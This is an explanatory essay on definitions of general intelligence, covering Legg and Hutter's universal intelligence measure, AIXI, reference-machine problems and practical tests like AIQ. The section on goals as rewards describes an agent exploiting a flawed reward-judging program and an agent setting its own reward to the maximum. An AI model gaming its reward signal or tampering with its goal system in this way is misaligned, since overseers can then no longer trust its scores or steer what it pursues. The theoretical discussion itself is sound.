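# Defining general intelligence: open-ended learning or achieving complex goals with uncertain resources

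## What a definition of general intelligence has to settle

General intelligence is the ability to cope with many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, rather than skill at a single task such as chess. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the idea later, largely because programs that beat chess champions could do nothing else. They call a machine that has it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Neither group has agreed on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers.

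Many of the definitions that AI researchers use belong to one of two families. A goal-achievement definition scores a system by how well it reaches goals across a range of environments. A learning definition scores a system by how well or how fast it acquires new abilities, or by how long it can keep acquiring them. The two kinds usually rank systems the same way, because a system that learns well tends to end up achieving a good deal. But they would disagree about two machines, an expert that does a thousand jobs well, from bookkeeping to bridge design, but can no longer learn, and a novice that can't do any job yet but can learn any job somebody gives it. A definition of general intelligence has to settle which of the two is more intelligent.

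The expert is more intelligent under a goal-achievement definition, at least for now, while the novice is more intelligent under a learning definition. The choice of definition rarely matters for people, because a woman who practises a thousand professions must have learnt them, so her achievements are good evidence that she can learn. The same achievements in a machine are not evidence that it can learn if its makers wrote the skills in by hand, or trained it and then permanently stopped the training.

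Companies that build AI face a version of this choice. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence described the system he has in mind as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Sutskever agreed when Patel summarized this as a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows every job. He also said that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead.

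Psychologists met the problem first. H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use the phrase to ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly, but the adult avoids mistakes that the child will make, including errors of reasoning. Legg and Hutter think that people who disagree about this have different time limits in mind. An examiner who wants the answer at once is mostly measuring experience, while one who will wait for ever may pass a dull system that tries every possible solution in turn. They settle on a definition between these extremes, in which intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Time also matters in the story of the expert and the novice, which leaves out how long the novice takes. If it needs a week for each job, it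 will catch up with the expert in about twenty years. If it needs a century for each, even two jobs will take it longer than a human lifetime.

### Doing or learning, and over which tasks

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 position paper by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must do tasks out of the box or be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. It lists four possible scopes: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Eight short definitions, half of them from Legg and Hutter's collection, can be classified roughly as follows.

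| Scope | The system must do the tasks | The system must learn the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Goertzel: "achieving complex goals in complex environments"; Kurzweil: using limited resources, time included, optimally to achieve goals | Woodrow: "the capacity to acquire capacity" |
| Anything important | Gardner: solving problems, or creating products, that some culture values | Goldfeder and colleagues: adapting to exceed humans at any human task, and to useful tasks beyond human reach |
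| Anything humans can do | Hassabis: doing "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | – |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work" | Sutskever: a mind that can learn every job |

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher, Ray Kurzweil is an AI researcher and inventor, Howard Gardner is a psychologist, and Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind. The bottom two rows hold human-anchored definitions, which judge a system by what people, or a stated share of people, can do. The IQ score is an extreme example, because it only ranks a person within a group. Legg and Hutter reject such a ranking for machines because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and because the group changes with every new model.

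The grid is useful, but neither of its questions accounts for limits on resources, which are part of Kurzweil's definition. A machine that finds the best chess move by searching a billion positions would land in the same cell as one that finds it after searching ten. The grid leaves out even more of Pei Wang's definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, because scarcity is central to it.

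The line between doing and learning is also disputed. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as what "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and Goldfeder and colleagues object that this stresses ability over adaptability. Legg and Hutter would not accept that description. On their account, the system does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn before it can do well, and its score reflects that learning. The two families of definitions therefore differ less than the column headings suggest. Both give credit for learning, but the goal-based family does so only when learning helps the system achieve its goals.

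Goldfeder and colleagues consider one further axis, which would separate systems that only behave intelligently from those that also have subjective experience. They leave it out because, in their view, it offers engineers no test.

### Agents, environments and rewards

To express any of these phrases mathematically, researchers need a model of a system and a task. The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with learning by trial and error, and Legg and Hutter give its simplest form. The agent is the system being judged, and the environment is everything the agent acts on and receives signals from. The two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In this formal sense, a person pressing buttons on a keyboard is an agent, and so is a program that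 prints the digits of a square root and ignores whatever comes back. The software industry uses "agent" much more loosely, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word has no standard definition there.

Legg and Hutter use reward to stand in for a goal because an examiner cannot explain a goal in words to every system worth measuring, just as they cannot explain one to a dog, but can reward the right behaviour. As researchers who study animal intelligence know well, this makes a low score hard to interpret, because the subject may have been unable to solve the problem or may never have worked out what the problem was.

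Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the environment tosses both coins, and before they settle the agent guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. If the guess is correct, the agent wins both coins, a reward of one dollar; otherwise it wins nothing. The agent sees how the coins fell before the next round begins.

A policy is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions. Formally it is a function, written π, that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. "Always guess one" is a policy. So is "count the heads, and change the guess if the coins look biased". The environment, written μ, is a function of the same sort, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Put a policy and an environment together and one can work out the expected value, which is the average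 total reward over all the ways in which the game might go, each weighted by its probability:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Always guessing one therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and either of the other fixed guesses earns 25. No policy does better than always guessing one. Now suppose that each coin lands heads with probability p. Two heads come up with probability p² and exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), so two is the better guess when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.8, the policy that always guesses one averages 32 cents a round for as long as the game lasts. A policy that counts heads loses a little while it gathers evidence, then averages about 64. The fixed policy is like the expert, optimal in the environment it was designed for, while the counting policy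 is like the novice, able to learn which environment it is in.

Which of two agents scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every later round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, the two are level at round 640, and the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 rounds. The notion of a goal doesn't determine which total to use, so a definition based on achieving goals has to include a rule for weighing early reward against late reward. The more weight the late rounds get, the more an agent gains from learning.

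### Measuring complexity

A definition that refers to "a wide range of environments" also needs some way to order them, because there are infinitely many possible environments and they cannot all be given equal weight. Simplicity is the natural candidate, because intelligent people already rely on it. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter use this example to show that, on intelligence tests, the simplest explanation is implicitly the correct one.

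Kolmogorov complexity makes "simplest" precise. The complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = the smallest length(p) such that U(p) = x

Here x is a string of zeros and ones, p is a program, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny complexity because a one-line program prints it ("write 0 a trillion times"). If the trillion digits come from coin tosses instead, then in all likelihood no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits, so almost all long strings are complex.

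The figure depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. But any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program, which is the same for every string. Legg and Hutter add that this constant will be small for "reasonable" machines. That qualification matters because, for short strings or simple environments, even a modest constant can outweigh the differences between them.

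The measure depends on K, which no program can compute for every string. People can find a shorter program than the one they have, but in general they cannot prove that no shorter one exists. Complexity also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a highly complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

### Definitions and tests

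If complexity is uncomputable, then so is any measure of intelligence that relies on it in full. Legg and Hutter argue that such a measure can still serve as a definition, because a definition fixes what intelligence is, while a test is a procedure for estimating in finite time how much of it a system has. They compare the case with randomness. Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as random when it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can look for every regularity, so statisticians run a long list of checks instead. If that list were the definition, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed every check, and it would count as random.

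The psychologist E. Boring took the opposite view, that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Goldfeder and colleagues do not go that far, but they hold that a definition nobody can measure "is not really much of a definition at all". The analogy with randomness only partly answers their objection. The mathematical definition of randomness is useful because statisticians can use it to judge whether one test is better than another, meaning that it catches more regularities. An uncomputable definition of intelligence is defensible on the same grounds if examiners can use it to judge which of two practical tests is closer to the ideal. If they cannot, Goldfeder and colleagues are right about it.

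The kind of test also affects how the expert and the novice compare. Most standard intelligence tests are what Legg and Hutter call static. They consist of one-off problems and measure what a person can do at the time of the test. In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the person adapts. The expert would get full marks on a static test drawn from its thousand jobs, and the novice would get none. A dynamic test on a new job would reverse the result. Psychologists seldom use dynamic tests, which take a lot of the examiner's time and leave more room for bias, but a computer can be the examiner when the test is for machines.

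### What makes a definition good

Defining intelligence means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called "explication". Such a definition cannot be true or false in the way that a measurement can. The standard example of success is Alan Turing's account of computability, which replaced the loose idea of a step-by-step procedure with an exact notion. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) offers it as the paradigm. Carnap judged explications by four standards: the new concept should be close to ordinary use, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, and Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, both apply these standards to intelligence, and Chen counts testability as part of fruitfulness.

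A definition can do very well on some of these criteria and still be worthless. Chen's example defines intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact, simple and easy to measure, but has nothing to do with what anyone means by the word. By contrast, the dictionary definition "the ability to understand and learn well" is close to ordinary use, but "understand" is as obscure as "intelligence". A definition need not match ordinary use perfectly, however. Zoologists got a better concept of fish by excluding whales, even though people at the time called whales fish.

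Ordinary use does not clearly favour either family of definitions. Wang's definition makes adaptation the core of intelligence, and a published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, because that is closer to how people speak of animals and human experts. Carnap's work on probability suggests why the dispute lasts. He found that scholars who argued over the meaning of "probability" meant two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may likewise have two meanings, achievement and the capacity to learn. Legg and Hutter disagree, as does Chen, who proposes a single definition based on prediction. If Carnap's diagnosis does apply to intelligence, the question about the expert and the novice has no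 answer until the person asking it says which meaning they intend.

Goldfeder and colleagues instead require a definition to be feasible, consistent with its own claim to generality, and assessable, and they reject nearly every rival on these grounds. They argue that learning definitions are easier to assess because speed of adaptation is an obvious thing to measure. But speed of adaptation can only be measured on particular tasks, which the examiner still has to choose. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that they have not defined the "utility" that their own definition uses to select tasks.

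Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks one common claim against rival definitions: that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance supports the claim, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. A definition from human psychometrics, which requires parity across the whole range of an educated adult's abilities, does not support it, because the systems had severe gaps, above all in storing long-term memories. A definition based on the efficiency of acquiring new skills does not support it either. Under a definition based on economic work, the claim can't be judged without evidence that machines have replaced workers on a large scale. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one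 author did the scoring, so the individual results may not hold for newer systems. Better systems would not necessarily end the disagreement, however, because the definitions set different requirements. Two of them compare systems with a well-educated adult, but one requires superiority on selected tasks and the other requires equality across all abilities. A defender of the claim can answer that the stricter definitions set the wrong standard. As Aguilera Briones observes, that is an argument about which definition to adopt, and further tests of the machines will not settle it.

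## Achieving goals in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that definition into a formula. Their measure, which they call universal intelligence, is the sum of an agent's expected rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones. No program can calculate it exactly, but the formula makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can examine them one at a time.

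### Building the formula

The formula starts from the value V(π, μ), the total reward that a policy π can expect in an environment μ. If an environment never ends, an agent that earns 1 per round and an agent that earns 0.5 both collect an infinite total, so unlimited totals can't be used to compare them. Reinforcement learning researchers usually deal with this by discounting, which means multiplying a reward i rounds ahead by γⁱ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away, so an agent gains little by planning more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon because some task always needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also want one definition of intelligence, not a different one for each value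 of γ.

They restrict the environments instead, and admit only those whose total reward can never exceed 1:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Each environment now determines how much early and late rewards count, because it can give most of its total reward in the first ten rounds or not until round one million. The explorer from the previous section, which overtook its rival only after 640 rounds, would score higher than its rival in some environments and lower in others, and the sum includes both kinds.

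Legg and Hutter next choose the set of environments, which they want to be as large as possible. They cannot use every conceivable environment, because most have no finite description, so an examiner could never run them and an agent would find little structure in them to learn. They therefore include all computable environments, meaning those for which a program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. This includes games of chance, since a very short program can give each side of a coin a probability of one half, even though no program can predict a series of tosses. Legg and Hutter add that known physics contains no law that is incomputable in this sense, so the set should include a good simulation of the actual universe. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, point out that the set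 also includes environments that change over time and ones where the agent has to cooperate with others.

Legg and Hutter weight each environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. They justify this by noting that the agent does not know which environment it is in and must choose among the many hypotheses that fit what it has seen so far. The usual rule is Occam's razor, which is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that follows this rule does well on average.

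An intelligent agent will not do well every time. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets each note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be saying yes, but the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

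Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. They call a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex. They use complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how an environment works, not to solutions. Describing an intricate environment correctly takes a long hypothesis, which is improbable under Occam's razor, so the environment gets little weight even if its rewards are easy to get.

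The complete formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set

where Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, stands for universal intelligence. With the encoding of programs that Legg and Hutter use, the weights add up to no more than 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half the reward in the 3-bit and 5-bit environments.

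| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 bits | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.001 | 0.078 |

The generalist scores 80 times as much, although it is mediocre at everything it does. Breadth alone does not explain the gap, because an agent that was perfect in environment A and useless everywhere else would score 0.125, more than the generalist. The formula favours generality only to the extent that the weight is spread over many environments that require different skills, and the reference machine determines how widely it is spread.

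### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by comparing agents of increasing ability. The least able agent acts at random. It collects some reward, because a few environments give reward whatever it does, but it never exploits a pattern.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is high, but that environment has a small weight because describing the rules of chess takes a fairly long program. Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter remark that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

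This goal-achievement definition ranks a very simple learning program above a world-class chess expert. The program keeps a table of the observations it has seen, the actions it took and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has earned the most reward after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose to any chess player, but it learns simple regularities in a huge number of environments. Knowing a thousand jobs would add little to the expert's score, because if each job took 100 bits to specify, all thousand together would carry about as much weight as a single environment of 90 bits.

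Legg and Hutter devise environments that expose the simple learner's limits. In one, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous action. It only has to alternate between "up" and "down", but the simple learner cannot do this because its table does not record its last action. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate.

Another environment is a playground slide. In round k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) and climbing gives none, but the agent slides down in the round after a climb, and sliding in round k gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, while one that keeps climbing and sliding collects 1/3. A learner that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs, while one that looks two rewards ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter conclude that more memory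 and more foresight raise universal intelligence, but their argument leaves out learning speed. A table that covers two rounds has many more entries to fill than a table that covers one, so the agent with the longer memory learns more slowly and may collect less in environments where rewards come early.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had devised some years earlier, ranks highest. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a starting probability in proportion to 2^(−K(μ)). It revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. If environments A and B from the table were the only candidates, they would start at 80 and 20 per cent. Suppose AIXI then receives a signal that A produces a tenth of the time and B nine tenths of the time. The probability of B rises to 69 per cent. AIXI chooses the action with the best average result across all the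 observations that could follow, assuming that it also takes the best action after each of those, and so on to the end of its life. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which develops a version of the agent for quantum computing, writes this calculation out as a long chain of such steps.

By construction, no agent has a higher universal intelligence than AIXI. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI gets the highest reward on average, using the weights it initially gives to environments, but not in every environment. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries an unfamiliar action whenever it expects the information to increase its later reward. AIXI is incomputable, and universal intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses, which Wang and others consider a mistake.

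### Goals as rewards

The formula equates achieving a goal with collecting reward. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal. Reward avoids this limit because an environment can give it for anything. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) claim that practically any problem fits this scheme, from playing chess to writing an award-winning novel.

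A novel is harder to score than a game of chess. The rules of chess determine who has won, but a novel needs a judge, which must also be a program because the environment is computable. An agent's score then shows how well its novel meets that program's criteria. If the program rates some bad novels as good, an agent that discovers this flaw scores at least as well as an agent that can write. The formula therefore measures how well an agent achieves goals only to the extent that the rewards match those goals.

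The source of the reward is also a problem. Legg and Hutter (2006) acknowledge in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that in people it arises inside the body, like the pain of touching something hot. Making reward part of the agent would reflect this, but the agent could then set its own reward to the maximum, much as people do with drugs, and the measure would become meaningless. Legg and Hutter think the most accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that monitors the environment and rewards the agent. For convenience, they fold the goal system into the environment. Their definition therefore assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the goal system. An examiner can arrange this fairly easily for a simulated game, but less easily for a machine that acts in the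 physical world.

### Simplicity as the weight

Environments have to be weighted unequally, both because the set is infinite and because no learner would do better on average than any other if all possible problems counted equally (the "no-free-lunch" theorem). Occam's razor is a respectable reason for favouring simple environments, since scientists and intelligence tests both rely on it. But it is a rule about what an agent should expect, so somebody could accept it and still think that success in a complicated environment, such as a hospital, is better evidence of intelligence than success in a game of alternating buttons.

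Genewein and colleagues similarly worry that their own framework averages over all computable worlds, which may not be what matters for systems meant to be useful in this one. They consider limiting the measure to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A gentler method is to choose a reference machine on which these tasks have short programs and so carry more weight.

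Legg and Veness explain how the choice of reference machine affects the weight of each environment. A machine that resembles the programming language Lisp gives more weight to environments built from lists, because they are simple on that machine, while one that resembles Prolog gives more weight to environments with logical rules. A more elaborate machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. At the extreme, it could mirror the real world so closely that the weight of each challenge matched how often an agent would meet it. Choosing a reference machine therefore brings the examiner's interests into a measure that was supposed to be independent of them.

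### The choice of reference machine

Researchers working on Kolmogorov complexity usually say that the choice of universal machine hardly matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the standard practice of proving only theorems that hold on every universal machine. The probabilities that two such machines assign to any sequence differ by at most a constant factor. This is good enough for pure prediction, because changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence.

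A constant factor can still be large. A 7-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of 128, and a 100-bit one by a factor of about 10³⁰. If the three environments in the table had complexities of 10 bits (A), 12 bits (B) and 3 bits (C) on another reference machine, the specialist would now score 0.125 and the generalist 0.0006. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change in this way. They propose allowing only simple reference machines, and expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

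Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can have an arbitrarily large effect on AIXI. Each reference machine produces a different universal prior, which is the set of starting probabilities AIXI gives to environments, and Leike and Hutter constructed priors that ruin AIXI's behaviour.

Their "indifference prior" applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m rounds. On the reference machine they design, every program starts with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions. If there are two possible actions, each bit decides whether the environment receives the action the agent chose or the opposite one. When averaged over all possible strings of bits, every policy has the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any action to another.

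The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow an arbitrarily chosen computable policy, such as always doing nothing. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's original mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. They call this outcome hell. They then form a new prior with a weight of 1/2 on the hell environment and ε/2 on the original mixture, where ε is a small number.

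If ε is 0.01, the hell environment starts out 100 times as probable as the original mixture. The two make identical predictions while the agent obeys the policy, so no observation during that time can change those odds. Disobedience leads to hell with a probability of about 99 per cent, so its expected reward is at most 0.0099 out of a maximum of 1. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects the policy to bring more than 0.01. Even if another course of action would bring 0.9, AIXI never discovers this because it would have to disobey first.

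Leike and Hutter show the harm with a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the policy favored by its prior gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI will still follow it and do worse than a player who tosses a coin. AIXI succeeds at this game if it cares only about the next reward, because it then ignores the possibility of hell later.

The consequences for universal intelligence are just as bad, because an agent's score is its expected reward in the mixture. An AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the examiner uses another. The examiner can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, putting nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that take a different first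 action score close to 1. Conversely, every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine.

The other claims for AIXI's optimality are not much stronger. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, since for any policy there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rival. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had also cited a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, but Leike and Hutter point out that this theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, which the definition uses. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, states the resulting theorem that AIXI is not asymptotically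 optimal, so it may fall short of the best possible behaviour however long it runs. AIXI does learn to predict correctly the rewards of the actions it takes, though not of those it avoids. Leike and Hutter thus conclude that AIXI, Hutter's own agent, is optimal only relative to a reference machine.

### Replies and repairs

One could object that nobody would choose such perverse machines. The indifference prior is contrived, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime and the construction fails if the agent lives longer. Leike and Hutter agree that both machines are unnatural, but they have no definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010. He assumed that machines simulate one another at random, with short translation programs more probable than long ones, and asked which machines would turn up most often in the long run, but the calculation has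 no stable answer.

Another proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the limit on program length would have to be very tight to exclude a dogmatic machine. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs 7 bits to simulate the original one. The number of bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the policy, which is tiny for a policy like doing nothing.

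Leike and Hutter attribute the underlying problem to AIXI's lack of exploration. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, so it may never correct a bias in its prior. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. But to do this, BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, a situation with low rewards and no way out, because the best policy inside a trap is easy to find.

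In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe AIQI, an agent that learns to predict the total reward following each of its actions instead of modelling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random a small fixed share of the time. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value, provided that its hypotheses include the true one about its own future rewards. AIXI cannot match this guarantee because its history fully determines its actions, and by a theorem they cite, no such agent can meet the same standard for any margin below a quarter of the maximum reward. But the guarantee concerns the distant future, while universal intelligence also counts the rewards an agent receives before then. The guarantee also compares AIQI with the best an agent could do from AIQI's present position,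 so AIQI still satisfies it after falling into a trap.

A third way to counter a bad prior is to give the agent experience. Legg and Veness note that a very powerful agent will score well on any reference machine if it can practise on sample environments before the test. Genewein and colleagues still describe the reference machine as a possible practical problem, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. This would help a strong agent overcome its starting assumptions, but two reference machines could still rank two weaker agents differently, and every agent that anybody can build is weaker than AIXI.

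Another defect of AIXI as a model of real machines is that it cannot represent a world containing itself or another AIXI, because it can reason only about computable things and is itself incomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of universal agents that are part of their environment, alongside other agents. It also repeats the warning that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally.

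### Turning the definition into a test

To compute a score, an examiner has to replace the incomputable K with a computable measure and the infinite sum with a sample. José Hernández-Orallo had built a test on related ideas in the late 1990s, before Legg and Hutter published their formula. In his C-test, people give the next letter in a series, and each series is rated by a measure of complexity that includes a program's running time as well as its length. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the answer is g, because the series alternates between one sequence that runs backwards from a and another that runs forwards in steps of two. People who took the test got plausible scores, but Legg and Hutter object that the test is passive, because completing a series never requires a person to act, explore or deal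 with the consequences.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive successor in 2010, the anytime intelligence test. An examiner can stop it at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. According to Legg and Veness, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would suit any subject, including robots, animals and extraterrestrials, without favouring humans. They proposed sampling environments at random and designing them so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

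Legg and Veness adopted both ideas for their own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine is a modified version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They generate a program at random, run it as an environment, record the agent's total reward, and repeat this thousands of times with new programs. The agent's score is the plain average:

AIQ = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

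The formula needs no explicit weights because shorter programs are sampled more often. On average, a particular 3-bit program comes up once in every eight draws, and a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024. Sampling this way avoids having to find the shortest program for each environment, which is extremely slow. For the C-test, establishing the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

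Legg and Veness added an instruction to BF that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They allowed 1,000 computing steps per round and discarded programs that exceeded the limit, since no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. They also discarded programs that never read the agent's action or never produced an output. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and every program ran twice, the second time with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They ran each trial for a fixed number of rounds and did not discount rewards, because discounting would give the least weight to the late rounds, when an agent has learnt most.

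They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random; scores zero by design |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-term value of each action in each situation |
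| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q(0) |
| HLQ(λ) | As Q(λ), but adjusts its own rate of learning |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

This is the order Legg and Veness expected. In shorter trials every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complicated model takes a long time to learn. So the ranking of agents depends on how much time they have, even in a test that averages over thousands of environments. MC-AIXI also did better the more futures it simulated, but a longer memory stopped helping beyond a certain point, at least in trials of 50,000 rounds.

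The results bear only slightly on the dispute over reference machines. Legg and Veness tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 different symbols instead of 5, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the computing limit, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. But these are small variations on one machine, and they admit that a single reference machine amounts to one data point, though they are somewhat encouraged that it was the first one they tried. When they looked at some of the sampled environments, they found that programs of fewer than five symbols produced nothing of interest, while by 30 symbols many environments were incomprehensible to them.

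Unlike most of today's AI systems, the agents in these trials learned each environment from scratch. Genewein and colleagues argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's design and training method together, scored over everything the system does while it learns. Comparing AIXI with a model that has finished training would require first giving AIXI the same training data. They use universal intelligence as a theoretical background for discussing stronger AI, not to score particular systems.

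### People against a simple learning program

In 2011, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues gave people a test of this general kind. As Legg and Veness describe it, each environment had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and rewards and punishments moved among the states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by running gzip, a file-compression program, on a description of it. People did no better than tabular Q-learning, a basic program that stores a number for each action in each state and updates the numbers as rewards come in.

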